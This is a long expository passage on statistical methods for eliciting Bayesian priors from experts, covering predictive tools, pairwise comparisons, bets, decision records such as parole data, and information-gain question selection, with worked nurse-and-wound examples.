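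Users may not notice that the prior for a coefficient carries roughly as much weight as data from 50 people, because the 100 estimates vary about as much as the results of 100 studies with 50 people each. The weight is the same whether the user has studied incomes for 20 years or is guessing, and adding more rows does not change it. She can widen the prior by making her example people more varied, but that describes how much people differ, not how unsure she is. Xiao and colleagues list ways of recording how sure users are as future work.

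The predictions can also look wrong for reasons unrelated to her beliefs. When the software simulates people, it draws age and education independently, even if she linked them in her dataset, so it may produce combinations she considers impossible. It also fits a separate curve to each coefficient, which loses any connection between the coefficients.

### The comparison with a parameter tool

Xiao and colleagues compared PriorWeaver with a tool in which users set priors for the coefficients by the roulette method. Both tools showed predictions afterwards. Each of the 17 participants, mostly students in computing and design fields, used one tool to set priors for predicting exam scores from study hours and attendance, and the other for predicting gym members' weight from height and exercise. The order and the pairing of tools with tasks varied across participants. A session lasted about 80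 minutes, including tutorials, questionnaires and interviews.

With the roulette tool, ten of the 17 participants guessed an average and a shape, looked at the predictions, and adjusted their guesses until the predictions seemed acceptable. The other seven converted what they knew about students or gym members into coefficients, in their heads or on paper, which is the work predictive elicitation is meant to do for them. One reasoned that a student with maximum study hours and perfect attendance should score 100, and concluded that both coefficients should be about 0.5.

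Seeing the predictions didn't much help people who didn't know which coefficient to change. One participant saw scores above 100 but didn't know how to get rid of them. With PriorWeaver, participants responded to such problems by adding or removing particular cases.

Participants rated PriorWeaver higher for comfort, clarity and ease of expression, and they thought its final priors agreed better with what they knew. The differences were statistically significant, although at least one reported p-value is too small for its test statistic (a Z of −2.28 gives about 0.02, not below 0.01). The predictions were also more sensible, with most scores between 20 and 100 and most weights between 40 and 150 kilograms. Participants' first attempts were already close to their final ones. But four people called the chart with several axes more tedious or harder to learn than the roulette tool, and one had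 no views on how some of the variables were related.

The participants were new to Bayesian analysis but knew some statistics. They rated their familiarity with ordinary statistics at 4.0 out of 5 and with linear models at 3.6, so they probably knew what a coefficient was. A nurse without statistical training might struggle more than they did with the roulette tool, but also with PriorWeaver's charts. The tasks also drew on everyday knowledge rather than years of experience.

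The evidence that the priors matched people's beliefs comes largely from the participants' own ratings and the researchers' judgement that the predictions looked reasonable. Neither would reveal that a prior was too wide or too narrow. The comparison also covers only regression coefficients, which are hard to picture. A nurse who places chips on the percentage of wounds that heal already works with something close to what she sees on the ward, so she has less to gain from describing data instead.

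## What can be learned from choices, comparisons and yes-or-no answers?

A facilitator can also ask the nurse a series of simple questions, such as which of two healing rates is more plausible or whether a chart of patients could be real. She doesn't have to state a probability or invent any data. The analyst then works out which belief would explain her answers.

### The response model

When the nurse gives quartiles, the analyst can measure how far a fitted curve misses them. A yes or a no leaves nothing to measure. The analyst instead needs a response model, which is an assumed probability of each answer z she might give to a query q, given what she believes. In their review, Mikkola and colleagues treat this as ordinary Bayesian inference, with the expert's belief as the unknown quantity. If b is a possible belief, then

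p(b given z) is proportional to p(z given q and b) × p(b)

Suppose the analyst thinks the nurse's belief is one of three curves, all equally likely. The analyst asks whether a healing rate of 40 or 60 per cent is more plausible, and the nurse answers 60. The analyst assumes that nine times out of ten she names the value where her curve is higher.

| Possible belief | Probability before | Chance that she says 60 | Probability after |
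|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(9,6) | 33% | 90% | 47% |
| Beta(17,11) | 33% | 90% | 47% |
| Beta(6,9) | 33% | 10% | 5% |

Because the model allows for slips, one careless answer can't permanently rule out a belief. If she chose 40 the next two times, Beta(6,9) would lead again. The other two curves are still tied, and no further comparison of this kind would separate them under this response model, although Beta(17,11) carries almost twice as much weight as the other.

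### Picking the most realistic graph

*Graphical prior elicitation in univariate models* (Casement and Kahle, 2018) proposes a method in which the expert mostly picks pictures. The nurse might see five bar charts, each showing how many of 100 imaginary patients healed and each simulated from a different healing rate. She picks the most realistic one, and the computer draws five more from a narrower range of rates. After several rounds, the range has narrowed to one rate, which the software uses as the peak of her prior.

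The software then asks roughly how many observations her experience is based on, and uses the answer as the weight of the prior. With a peak at m and a weight of n, the beta curve has

a = 1 + m(n−2) and b = n − a

A peak of 0.615 and an answer of 15 give Beta(9,6).

The width therefore depends entirely on that last answer. A nurse who has treated 200 such wounds may well say 200, which gives about Beta(123,77), with quartiles less than five percentage points apart. This would be reasonable if she remembered every outcome and her patients were a random sample of those the economist cares about, but neither is likely. Falconer and colleagues report in their review that Casement and Kahle suggest their method greatly reduces training time, but the reviewers think experts still need some statistical understanding to use it.

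### Letting the choices set the width

In *The phoropter method*, Casement and Kahle (2022) dropped the question about experience. They named the new method after the instrument opticians use when asking which of two lenses is clearer.

The nurse first gives a typical result, such as 67 healed out of 100. She can look at nine charts generated from that rate to see how much they vary by chance. Then she sees two charts at a time, one from the current rate and one from a new rate the computer proposes. Both use the same random numbers, so they differ only because the rates differ. She can answer that the new chart is more likely, that the current one is, or that they are equally likely. If she chooses the current one, she also picks how much more likely it is from three options, which stand for odds of 3, 25 and a million to one.

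If she finds the new chart at least as likely as the current one, the software moves to the new rate. Otherwise it moves there with a probability of one divided by the odds, which is one in three for the mildest degree. After 100 selections, the software fits a beta curve to the rates along the way.

This is a version of the Metropolis algorithm, a standard way to sample from a distribution by comparing its height at different points, with the nurse making the comparisons. In the long run, the procedure spends time at each rate in proportion to how plausible she finds it. Psychologists study categories in a similar way, by asking people whether each figure in a long series has, for example, the shape of a cat. Mikkola and colleagues think such methods might be a benchmark for other kinds of elicitation.

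The width of a nurse's prior can be inferred from how much more likely the nurse says one chart is than the other. A rate of 60 per cent is 3.4 times as plausible as one of 40 under Beta(9,6), and 11.4 times as plausible under Beta(17,11). The closest answer options are 3 and 25 respectively, so nurses with these two beliefs would answer differently. But about two thirds of the time, the computer proposes a rate within five points of the current one. A rate of 60 is only 1.1 times as plausible as one of 55 under the first curve and 1.2 times under the second, so both nurses would probably call those charts equally likely. Most of the selections therefore reveal little about the width.

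Casement and Kahle used simulation to test how much error rounding the odds introduces. They measured the error as the largest difference between the probabilities that the exact and resulting distributions assign to any event. It averaged between 10 and 13 per cent with one degree, about 4 or 5 per cent with two, and 2 to 3 per cent with three.

These simulations used 5,000 steps and an expert who judged every ratio correctly before rounding it. By a rough calculation, 100 selections by a nurse give only as much information as a handful of independent draws from her belief, because the steps are small compared with the width of Beta(9,6). A run this short tends to miss part of the range, which makes the fitted prior too narrow.

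The method also assumes that the nurse's comparison of two charts matches the relative plausibility of the two healing rates. This is nearly true with 100 patients per chart. If her belief is Beta(9,6), she should find 60 healed patients 2.9 times as likely as 40, close to the ratio of 3.4 for the rates themselves. With ten patients per chart, she should find six healed only 1.65 times as likely as four, because small groups vary more by chance, and the resulting prior would be too wide.

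The review by Falconer and colleagues describes an even simpler task, devised by Thomas and co-workers. The expert looks at one simulated dataset at a time and says whether it could be real. A program estimates how the chance of a yes depends on the parameter, and Bayes' rule turns this into a prior. But the prior's width depends on how strict the expert is. If the program starts from a flat prior and the nurse accepts every chart with 45 to 75 healed patients out of 100, the resulting prior is about as wide as a belief based on 30 patients. If she is more lenient and accepts 35 to 85 healed patients, it is about as wide as one based on ten, although her opinion about wounds may be the same.

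### Decisions the expert has already made

The facilitator may not need to ask anything if the expert's past decisions are on record. A nurse who refers a patient to a surgeon presumably doubts that the patient's wound will heal without one. *Eliciting Informative Priors by Modelling Expert Decision Making* (Falconer, Frank and colleagues, 2023) proposed inferring priors from such records. Experts take real decisions seriously because they have consequences, unlike hypothetical bets or choices.

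The method requires an undesirable event, a decision meant to prevent it, and records of many past cases, including the information behind each decision. In the paper's example, the event is a released prisoner committing another crime, and the preventive decision is to refuse parole. The data covered 9,580 first interviews with the New York State Parole Board, which granted parole in 2,618 of them.

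The researchers fitted a logistic regression, which gives the probability of a yes-or-no outcome from a set of variables, here including the prisoner's age, gender, ethnicity, offence and sentence. To get a prior for a new prisoner, they drew 100 sets of coefficients from the model's posterior, calculated the probability of refusal from each, and fitted a beta curve to the 100 results. They used this curve as the board's prior for the probability that the prisoner would reoffend.

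The model correctly predicted about 79.5 per cent of the decisions in cases held back from the fitting. That is a modest gain, since always predicting refusal would be right about 73 per cent of the time.

The larger problem is inferring the board's beliefs about risk from its refusals. Falconer and colleagues conjecture that uncertainty about the decision reflects the board's uncertainty about whether the prisoner will reoffend. But a cautious board might refuse anyone whose risk it puts above 20 per cent. It would then refuse a prisoner with a 30 per cent risk almost every time, and the method would put the board's belief close to 100 per cent. In one of the paper's examples, the prior for a 29-year-old man whose main conviction was for driving under the influence is about Beta(1181,7), which has a mean of 0.994. This is believable as a forecast that the board would refuse him parole, but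 not as anyone's opinion of his chance of reoffending.

The prior's width has a similar flaw. The prior carries as much weight as almost 1,200 observations because its width reflects how precisely 7,664 past decisions determine the regression coefficients. Twice as many records would make the prior narrower still, even if the board members were no surer about this man.

The method also showed that the decisions were associated with ethnicity. When the researchers removed ethnicity from the model, accuracy fell to 78.3 per cent, and changing only a prisoner's recorded ethnicity visibly shifted the prior for that prisoner. They point out that ethnicity may stand in for something missing from the data, such as socioeconomic status. Either way, a prior built from past decisions carries over any bias in them. The researchers leave testing the accuracy of the priors to future work.

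The expert needs no statistical training and may not even have to be present, but the analyst must be skilled enough to model someone else's decisions. The method works only for questions on which people have been making decisions.

### Comparing pairs of values

In *Preferential Normalizing Flows*, Mikkola, Acerbi and Klami (2024) set out to elicit priors of almost any shape, for several quantities at once. People are bad at stating how quantities vary together, but they can compare combinations. The nurse might say whether a clinic where 60 per cent of wounds heal and 5 per cent become infected is more plausible than one where 50 per cent heal and 20 per cent become infected. Enough such answers show that she expects high infection rates to go with low healing rates.

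The method works as follows. The computer proposes two or more combinations, and the expert picks the most plausible or ranks them all. The response model assumes that she gives each option a score, equal to the logarithm of her curve's height there plus a random error, and picks the highest score. The errors follow an exponential distribution, with a number s that sets how small they are. If x is the more plausible of two options and y the less plausible, she picks x with probability

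1 − ½ × (p(y)/p(x))^s

The probability is one half when the options are equally plausible and rises towards one as the gap grows.

The prior is a normalizing flow, a neural network that transforms a simple distribution, such as a bell curve, into a more complicated one. The computer searches for a flow that makes the expert's answers likely. With few answers, a model this flexible may concentrate probability on a few points or place it in regions that no question covered. To prevent this, the researchers also assume that the options the expert preferred lie in regions of high probability. With this assumption, ten rankings were enough to recover the correct distribution in one illustration. The researchers tested the method on simulated experts and on a large language model.

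Mikkola, Acerbi and Klami (2025), in *Score-Based Density Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, rely on comparisons of two options, which are easier to answer than rankings. They start from the distribution of the winners, which is flatter than the expert's belief because even an implausible option can win against a worse one. The 2024 paper approximated the belief by raising the winners' distribution to a fixed power. In the new paper, they prove that the correction varies from option to option, and they give a formula for it. Their method was substantially more accurate, but it needed hundreds to thousands of comparisons from simulated experts. At ten seconds each, a thousand comparisons would take a nurse almost three hours.

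### Why comparing values does not fix the width

Suppose the nurse never makes a mistake. When she compares two healing rates, she names the one where her curve is higher. The height of Beta(9,6) at θ is proportional to

θ^8 × (1−θ)^5

and the height of Beta(17,11) is proportional to

θ^16 × (1−θ)^10

which is the square of the first. Squaring positive numbers never changes their order. If 60 beats 40 under one curve, it beats 40 under the other, and so for every pair. The analyst could ask a million questions without finding out which of the two beliefs she holds.

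Any other positive power preserves the order too, so the range of possible priors is enormous.

| Power of the Beta(9,6) curve | Prior | Weight in patients | Chance that fewer than half of wounds heal |
|---|---|---|---|
| ¼ | Beta(3,2.25) | 5 | 36% |
| 1 | Beta(9,6) | 15 | 21% |
| 2 | Beta(17,11) | 28 | 12% |
| 10 | Beta(81,51) | 132 | 0.4% |

Nurses with these four beliefs would all name 61.5 per cent as the most plausible rate and would agree on every comparison. Mikkola and colleagues (2024) prove more generally that error-free rankings cannot distinguish a distribution from any other that puts all values in the same order. Longer rankings don't help, because a ranking is only a set of comparisons.

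Error-free comparisons show where the peak is and which values on either side of it are equally plausible. This information matters when the curve's shape is unknown. For a beta curve with a single hump, comparisons add nothing once the peak is known, so the 2018 graph method has to ask about experience separately.

The argument applies to single values, not ranges. Suppose the facilitator asks whether the true rate is more likely to be inside or outside the range 53 to 68 per cent. The nurse with Beta(9,6) should say outside, and the one with Beta(17,11) should say inside. The bisection method uses judgements of this kind, but judging the probability of a whole range is harder than saying which of two values seems more plausible.

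### Learning the width from mistakes

People make more mistakes when two options are close, so an expert with a wide, flat curve will contradict herself more often than one with a narrow curve. The response model in the 2024 paper quantifies this effect.

| Belief | s | Chance that she picks 60 over 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(9,6) | 1 | 85% |
| Beta(17,11) | 1 | 96% |
| Beta(17,11) | ½ | 85% |

If the analyst knows that s is 1, the frequency of slips shows which of the two beliefs the nurse holds. But a nurse with the narrower belief and an s of ½ behaves exactly like one with the wider belief and an s of 1. This is true for every pair of values, because halving s undoes the squaring. Repeating the same questions does not help the analyst tell the two nurses apart, because it only gives a more precise measure of the same slips.

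The analyst must therefore make an assumption about how error-prone the expert is. Mikkola and colleagues state in the 2025 paper that recovering the belief exactly requires knowing both the form and the size of the errors. They treat both as known and check how robust their results are to this choice. In a simulation, the researcher sets the errors, but nobody knows the right s for a real nurse. If the analyst assumes s is 1, but the nurse is tired and the correct value is ½, her Beta(17,11) will come out as Beta(9,6), and the analyst will mistake her fatigue for doubt about wounds. If she is more careful than the analyst assumes, she will seem surer than she is.

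An analyst could try to measure s beforehand by showing her data that determine what she ought to believe, as in the York experiment with the fictitious pills, and counting her slips. The analyst would still have to assume that she is as reliable about her own patients as about an invented disease.

### Comparing an event with a known chance

The other remedy is to have the expert compare the event with one of known probability. The facilitator describes an urn of 100 balls, 17 of them red, and asks, "Which would you rather bet on, that fewer than half of these wounds heal, or that you draw a red ball?" A nurse whose belief is Beta(9,6) thinks there is a 21 per cent chance that fewer than half heal, and should choose that bet. A nurse whose belief is Beta(17,11) puts the chance at 12 per cent and should choose the urn. One error-free answer is therefore enough to tell these two beliefs apart,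 which a million comparisons of values could not do.

Falconer and colleagues describe the probability wheel in their review. The expert chooses between winning a prize if a spinner lands on the grey part of a disc and winning it if the event happens. The facilitator changes the size of the grey part until the expert has no preference. The grey share of the disc is then the expert's probability for the event.

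The stakes of a bet can also take the place of the urn. Suppose the nurse can take either side of a bet. The first side wins £80 if fewer than half the wounds heal and loses £20 otherwise. If p is her probability that fewer than half heal, this side is worth 80p − 20(1−p) pounds to her on average, and the other side is worth the negative of that. If she prefers the first side, p must be at least 20/100. This assumes that she cares only about the average, but many people dislike a possible loss more than they like an equal gain.

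This approach takes many questions. If each answer halves the remaining range, six comparisons narrow the probability of one event to within about two percentage points. Specifying a prior requires the probabilities of several events, and three would take 18 comparisons. Falconer and colleagues warn that making many bets can tire the expert, and suggest that betting may be better suited to finding a single probability than a whole distribution.

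Many people also prefer a bet with known odds to one with unknown odds. The nurse may choose the urn even though she thinks a poor healing rate is slightly more likely than a red ball, and the analyst will then underestimate her probability. The facilitator can check for this by also asking about the opposite event. If the two probabilities add up to much less than 100 per cent, she is probably avoiding the unknown odds. Another problem is that the bet may be impossible to settle, since nobody may ever learn the true healing rate. A bet on the next 20 patients avoids this, but the analyst must then allow for chance variation among them.

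### Comparing causes

Some methods ask experts to compare categories or causes instead of values. In the analytic hierarchy process, experts compare every pair of categories on a scale from 1 to 9. The same review gives the example of a security system that may fail at four kinds of site. The expert judges failure much more likely in industrial areas than anywhere else, and the calculation gives those areas almost two thirds of the total weight. The weights are only relative, so they would be the same whether the system failed every week or once a century.

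*A Mathematical Optimization Approach for Expert-Informed Bayesian Best Subset Selection* (Alexander and Mortveit, 2026) uses pairwise judgements to help decide which variables belong in a regression. Each expert says which of two variables is more important for predicting the outcome, and can skip pairs they have no view on. The share of its comparisons that a variable wins becomes the prior probability that it belongs in the model.

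The computer then looks for the set of variables that makes the following as small as possible:

(sum of squared errors)/(2σ²) − sum of ln(e/(1−e)) over the variables included

Here σ² is the variance of the noise in the data. Suppose four nurses each compare diabetes with three other possible causes of slow healing, and diabetes wins 9 of the 12 comparisons. Its win rate is 0.75, so including it lowers the total by ln 3, or about 1.1, apart from any change in the first term. A variable with a win rate of 0.25 has to reduce the first term by more than 1.1 to be included. A rate of 0.5 has no effect. The first term grows with the sample and the second does not, so the experts' comparisons matter less as data accumulate, unless a win rate is exactly 0 or 1, which forces the variable out or in regardless of the data.

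The paper, dated June 2026, describes planned tests with simulated expert opinions but has no results yet. Its method already has one visible weakness. If a single consistent nurse compares every pair, her top variable wins every time and gets a rate of 1, and her bottom variable gets 0. The model must then include the top variable and exclude the bottom one whatever the data show, although she never claimed to be certain about either. As with healing rates, her comparisons show how she ranks the variables but not how strongly she believes in each. A nurse who thinks all ten candidate variables matter could give the same answers to all 45 questions as one who thinks only two do.

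## How should each next question be chosen?

A nurse who compares ten variables in pairs must answer 45 questions, and some of her answers will give the analyst almost no new information. If she has already said that diabetes matters more than age, and age more than smoking, the analyst can guess that she will rank diabetes above smoking. A program that tracks her answers can skip that question and move to another.

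In their review, Mikkola and colleagues distinguish one-shot elicitation, in which the expert answers a fixed set of questions, from sequential elicitation, in which her answers affect what comes next. Software that redraws the curve when the nurse moves a chip is interactive, but it does not choose a question. Bisection is sequential only in a limited sense, because the facilitator puts the nurse's median into the next question but always asks for the same three values in the same order. In the phoropter method, her choices guide the search, but the computer proposes each new healing rate at random, regardless of how much her answer is likely to reveal.

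### Expected information gain

To choose well, the program needs a measure of what an answer is worth before it hears the answer. The usual measure comes from information theory, which counts uncertainty in bits. If the nurse will give one answer with probability p and the other with probability 1−p, the uncertainty about her answer is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p)

This is 1 bit when both answers are equally likely, 0.47 bits when one of them has a 90 per cent chance, and zero when the analyst knows what she will say. The expected information gain of a question q is

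gain(q) = H(answer to q) − average of H(answer to q, given b)

The average is taken over the beliefs b that she may hold, weighted by their current probabilities. The first term is the analyst's total uncertainty about her answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain even if the analyst knew her belief exactly, because she sometimes slips or guesses. The difference is how much her answer should, on average, reduce the analyst's uncertainty about her belief.

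*Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011) describes this as looking for the question on which the possible beliefs disagree most. The formula is also convenient to compute because, as Bonilla, Zhao and Steinberg point out in *Causal Preference Elicitation* (2026), the program only has to work out the uncertainty over a few possible answers rather than over an enormous set of possible beliefs.

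In the earlier example, the analyst thought the nurse's belief was equally likely to be Beta(9,6), Beta(17,11) or Beta(6,9), and expected her, nine times out of ten, to give the answer that fits her belief. The table shows the gain in bits from three questions.

| Question | At the start | After she has named 60 over 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Is a healing rate of 40 or 60 per cent more plausible? | 0.48 | 0.12 |
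| Would you rather bet that fewer than half heal, or on drawing one of 17 red balls among 100? | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| Is 61 or 62 per cent more plausible? | about 0 | about 0 |

At the start, comparing 40 with 60 is as useful as offering the bet. Once she has named 60, repeating that comparison can do little more than confirm that Beta(6,9) is unlikely, but the bet helps distinguish between the two curves that are still equally likely. If she now prefers to bet on the wounds, the probability of Beta(9,6) rises from 47 to 82 per cent.

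Her choice between 61 and 62 is the hardest of the three to predict, but it wouldn't help identify which curve she holds. The values are so close that she would be guessing whichever curve she held, and the nine-in-ten rule can't apply. A program that always chose the question with the least predictable answer would pick this one.

The whole procedure is a loop:

1. List the beliefs the expert may hold and give each a probability.
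2. For every available question, predict her answer under each belief and calculate the gain.
3. Ask the question with the largest gain.
4. Multiply the probability of each belief by the chance it gave to her actual answer, and rescale so that the total is 100 per cent.
5. Go back to step 2, unless a stopping rule says that enough is known.

### Finding one median among sixteen values

Suppose the analyst wants only the nurse's median and considers 16 values equally likely, spaced four points apart from 30 to 90 per cent. The facilitator asks, "Is the true figure more likely to be above or below 60 per cent?" A faultless answer removes half the candidates, so four answers are enough. The starting uncertainty is log₂ 16 = 4 bits, and each answer supplies 1 bit. When the candidates are not equally likely and the starting uncertainty is H bits, the best strategy takes between H and H+1 faultless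 answers on average, as Dagan, Filmus and colleagues (2018) recount in *The entropy of lies*.

The nurse's median is just above 60, so the nearest candidate is 62. She should answer "above 60", "below 76", "below 68" and "below 64". But suppose she misreads the second question and says "above 76". A program that treats every answer as correct will then search only 78 to 90. She answers the next two questions correctly, and the search ends at 78 with no sign of the error.

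If one answer in five is wrong, all four answers will be right only 41 per cent of the time. The program then has to allow for errors, which makes each answer much less informative. Even when both answers are equally likely, the expert's inconsistency accounts for H(0.2) = 0.72 of the 1 bit, leaving a gain of at most 0.28 bits. The search needs 4 bits, and 4 / 0.28 is a little over 14, so it takes about 15 answers on average, even with ideal questions in the best order. *On Decentralized Estimation with Active Queries* (2013) gives the general limit for several people answering at once, which is the sum of the information each person's answers can carry.

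*Collaborative 20 Questions for Target Localization* (2013) describes a result by Jedynak that an ideal question splits the current probability in half. When the nurse says "above 60", the program keeps all 16 candidates. Each of the upper eight rises from 6.25 to 10 per cent, and each of the lower eight falls to 2.5 per cent. The halfway point is now 72, not the 76 it would be if the lower eight were discarded, so the program asks about 72. It can still return to values below 60 if later answers contradict her first one. A cruder approach is to ask each of the original four questions five times and take the majority answer. That requires 20 answers and finds the right value only 79 per cent of the time.

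Errors add fewer questions when their number has a known limit. Dagan and colleagues prove a formula that implies each false answer the search must tolerate adds roughly two questions when there are 16 equally likely candidates. They also show that "above or below" questions do nearly as well as any others, so the facilitator doesn't need more elaborate ones.

Still, 15 answers give only the median, accurate to about two percentage points, and not the width of the prior. Searching for each quartile in the same way would take the total towards 45. If the nurse can name a median herself, one reply may supply all 4 bits. *Beyond Labels* (2026) gives a similar count for people who teach a program which words are positive and which are negative. A two-way label carries at most 1 bit and takes an estimated 4.37 seconds. The program needs 1,310 labels to reach 75 per cent accuracy, which takes over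 an hour and a half even though each question is very easy.

### Choosing the next simulation

Experts can also give yes-or-no answers about whether a simulated dataset could be real. Thomas, Pesonen and Corander (2020), in *Probabilistic Elicitation of Expert Knowledge Through Assessment of Computer Simulations*, combined this task with a rule for choosing the next simulation. The program first shows datasets from an evenly spaced grid of parameter values. It then uses the answers to fit a Gaussian process, a flexible curve that estimates the chance of a yes at each value, with a margin of uncertainty around it. The next dataset comes from the value where the curve plus its margin is highest, which favours values that look realistic or where the curve is still uncertain. The program refits the curve after each answer.

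In a second version, the expert picks the more realistic of two datasets. One comes from the value that currently looks best, and the other from the value whose comparison with it is most uncertain.

The first test used an automated expert that assumed a coin was fair and rejected any dataset of 100 tosses with fewer than 35 or more than 65 heads. It judged 21 datasets from the grid and 79 that the program chose. In the paired version, it judged 15 pairs from a grid and 85 that the program chose. Both versions produced a prior centred on one half, with a noticeable spread even though the expert was certain the coin was fair. In the first version, the spread came from the expert's rule for rejecting datasets.

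Thomas and colleagues then asked five Norwegians to judge how 100 voters from a random neighbourhood might divide among political parties, in Norway and in the United States. The simulations' parameter runs from 0 to 1, and higher values spread the voters across more parties. Few people could say anything about this number directly. The experts judged 50 single simulations and 50 pairs, and the researchers averaged their priors.

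| Task | United States: mean (standard deviation) | Norway: mean (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Single simulations | 0.40 (0.26) | 0.46 (0.25) |
| Pairs | 0.29 (0.21) | 0.42 (0.20) |

Both tasks correctly put Norway higher. In the latest elections, seven Norwegian parties each won more than 4 per cent of the vote, compared with two American candidates. But the priors are wide. A flat prior from 0 to 1 has a standard deviation of 0.29, so judging single simulations barely narrowed the prior, though part of the width comes from disagreement among the five people.

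Some experts rejected almost every simulation, which left their own priors nearly flat. Such frequent rejection can also mean that the model cannot produce realistic data, and Thomas and colleagues suggest treating a low overall probability of acceptance as a warning sign.

The study doesn't show how much the selection rule helped, because nobody answered the same number of questions in a random or fixed order. The rule for single simulations may also be poorly suited to the purpose. In the coin test, it settled on datasets near the peak of the prior. Questions there reveal little about the prior's width, which depends on where the expert starts to say no.

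### Asking which variables matter

Daee, Peltola and colleagues (2016) compared chosen questions with random ones in *Knowledge Elicitation via Sequential Probabilistic Inference for High-Dimensional Prediction*. They studied regression with more variables than cases, such as predicting a restaurant's star rating from the words in a review, with 100 reviews and 465 different words. The expert says whether a word is relevant to the rating, irrelevant or uncertain. The program asks about the word for which an answer would, on average, change its predictions most. Because the program uses the reviews to choose its questions, the method goes beyond eliciting a prior, but the expert never has to look at the reviews.

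A simulated expert answered first, using several thousand other reviews. With no answers, the mean squared error of the predictions was 1.2036. The table shows how many answers or extra reviews it took to reduce the error.

| Error reached | Chosen questions | Random questions | Chosen extra reviews | Random extra reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.20 | 3 | 30 | 3 | 21 |
| 1.18 | 25 | 185 | 12 | 94 |
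| 1.16 | 85 | 324 | 44 | 241 |

Choosing the questions reduced the number needed by a factor of four to ten, but the error fell only slightly, by less than 4 per cent to 1.16.

Ten students and researchers then marked all 824 words in a set of kitchen appliance reviews, and the program used their stored answers. The chosen order beat the random order for all ten, from the first answer on. Because they had marked every word beforehand, the study could not show whether the order of the questions would have changed their answers.

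A follow-up from 2019, *Human-in-the-loop Active Covariance Learning for Improving Prediction in Small Data Sets*, has the program choose pairs of variables to ask about. The method worked for up to about 500 variables (almost 125,000 pairs), but the computation became infeasible with more than a thousand.

Researchers have since paid more attention to what the information should be about. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) argues that a program seeking information about a model's parameters may ask questions that hardly affect the predictions of interest. Such questions may also hardly affect a decision. Suppose the economist will buy a dressing if the chance that fewer than half of wounds heal is below 25 per cent. That chance is 21 per cent under Beta(9,6), 12 per cent under Beta(17,11) and 79 per cent under Beta(6,9), so the decision depends only on whether the nurse's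 belief is Beta(6,9). After she has named 60 over 40, the bet gives 0.53 bits about her belief but only 0.03 bits about the decision. Repeating the comparison gives 0.12 bits about the decision, so it is now the better question.

*Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes* (2026) applies this idea to clinicians who compare patients' outcomes two at a time. The program picks the comparisons that should be most informative about the final estimate of a treatment's effect. In tests that included partly simulated data on Parkinson's disease with 13 outcomes, this method gave smaller errors and better treatment decisions for the same number of questions.

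Bonilla and colleagues moved from asking which variables matter to asking which ones cause others. Their program has the expert say whether variable A directly affects variable B, B directly affects A, or neither. In a test on 11 proteins, a simulated expert answered from a published network with 17 links. Asking 40 selected questions removed about 14 errors from the network the program had inferred.

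In a second test, with 50 genes, choosing each question afresh after every answer gave better results than ranking all the questions at the start. The fixed ranking worked well for a while and then stopped helping, and by 100 questions the sequential program was clearly ahead. Asking about whichever link was most uncertain made the results worse as the questions went on. All the answers were simulated, so these tests don't show whether biologists could give them.

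Another recent approach replaces the expert with a language model. In *LLM Sparsity Prior for Robust Feature Selection* (2026), the model rates the relevance of each clinical variable from 1 to 5, and the ratings set the prior for including that variable. This removes the problem of expert fatigue, so the number of questions doesn't need to be limited for that reason. But in one of the comparisons, using the unadjusted ratings beat the standard method on only two of five datasets.

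### When the response model is wrong

Sequential elicitation uses the response model both to choose each question and to interpret the answer. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, simulated what happens when that model is wrong. Their program learned how much weight a person gives to each of five features when choosing who should receive a scarce resource. These weights are preferences, not beliefs about a quantity, but the program chose its questions by the same criterion, information gain.

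The simulated people matched the program's assumptions except when they were torn or indifferent. In those cases, some chose at random, some went by the feature they cared about most, and some favoured the candidate most like themselves. Questioning continued until the program's estimates stopped changing, but the final weights were off by 14 to 24 per cent of the largest possible error.

Decisions based on these weights lost on average at most 2.6 per cent of the available benefit, but the worst lost 17 to 39 per cent. Stable estimates can therefore still be wrong. Flanigan and Si found that a program could learn considerably faster if people were allowed to say they were undecided.

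Bonilla and colleagues report more encouraging results with experts who were biased, abstained or made many more errors than assumed in the program. Their method of choosing questions performed better than the alternatives or about as well, but all the methods used the same wrong model.

An expert's error rate is especially unlikely to be constant in a search for a median. The program increasingly asks about values that the nurse finds almost equally likely to be too high or too low, and she will make the most mistakes on those. Each mistake does little harm, since 58 is nearly as good an answer as 62, but the program will waste questions on a distinction she can't make.

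Experts also differ in how they answer. Lin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Discovery Should Embrace the Wisdom of the Crowd*, asked 20 people to score possible causal links among eight variables, such as smoking and bronchitis. Some gave scores near the extremes throughout, while others' scores varied widely from question to question. Lin and colleagues suggest repeating questions to experts whose answers are noisy. Repeats also help measure the noise. If the nurse errs independently one time in five, she should contradict herself on about a third of repeated questions. But she may remember her first answer, which would make her look more reliable than she is.

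### Anchors and strange questions

The updating step treats each answer as if it depended only on the nurse's belief and the current question. But in O'Hagan's census exercise, the first number people considered affected their later answers. A search that opens with 60 per cent may therefore pull the nurse's answers towards 60, and the program will then ask about nearby values, which may pull them further. Bonilla and colleagues acknowledge that an expert's judgements may be correlated, but leave this to future work.

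The numbers in earlier questions can influence an expert's later answers. This can happen with a fixed questionnaire too, but there every expert sees the same numbers in the same order. With a sequential program, two experts' answers may differ because of their beliefs or because they received different questions. If there are several experts, the facilitator could start half of them from a high value and half from a low one, and see whether the two groups' final answers differ.

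The formula also doesn't account for whether a question makes sense to the person answering. Suppose the program is estimating how much longer large wounds take to heal. Predictions from different slopes differ most for the largest wounds, so the program will choose a question about a wound of 40 square centimetres, even though the nurse may have seen only one or two that size. If the response model assumes the same error in her answer as for ordinary wounds, the program will give the most weight to the answer she knows least about. A sensible precaution is to let the program choose only from questions that a clinician has already checked, although the answers will then be somewhat less informative.

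### When to stop

The simplest rule is to ask a fixed number of questions. People can answer only so many before they grow tired or impatient, as *Bayesian Optimization Augmented with Actively Elicited Expert Knowledge* (2022) notes. The program in *Human-LLM Collaborative Feature Engineering for Tabular Data* (2026) instead decides separately whether to ask each question. It consults the human only if the answer could improve on its current choice and the expected benefit justifies the effort of answering.

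A third possibility is to stop once the result is accurate enough. Calvo Pascual and Mazurek (2026) tested such a rule in *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support*, for people who want to find the best of several options by comparing them in pairs. Comparing every pair of 15 options would take 105 questions. After each answer, the program calculates an upper limit on the probability that the current leader is more than 5 per cent worse than the best option. It stops when this limit falls to 10 per cent, or when it reaches a maximum number of questions.

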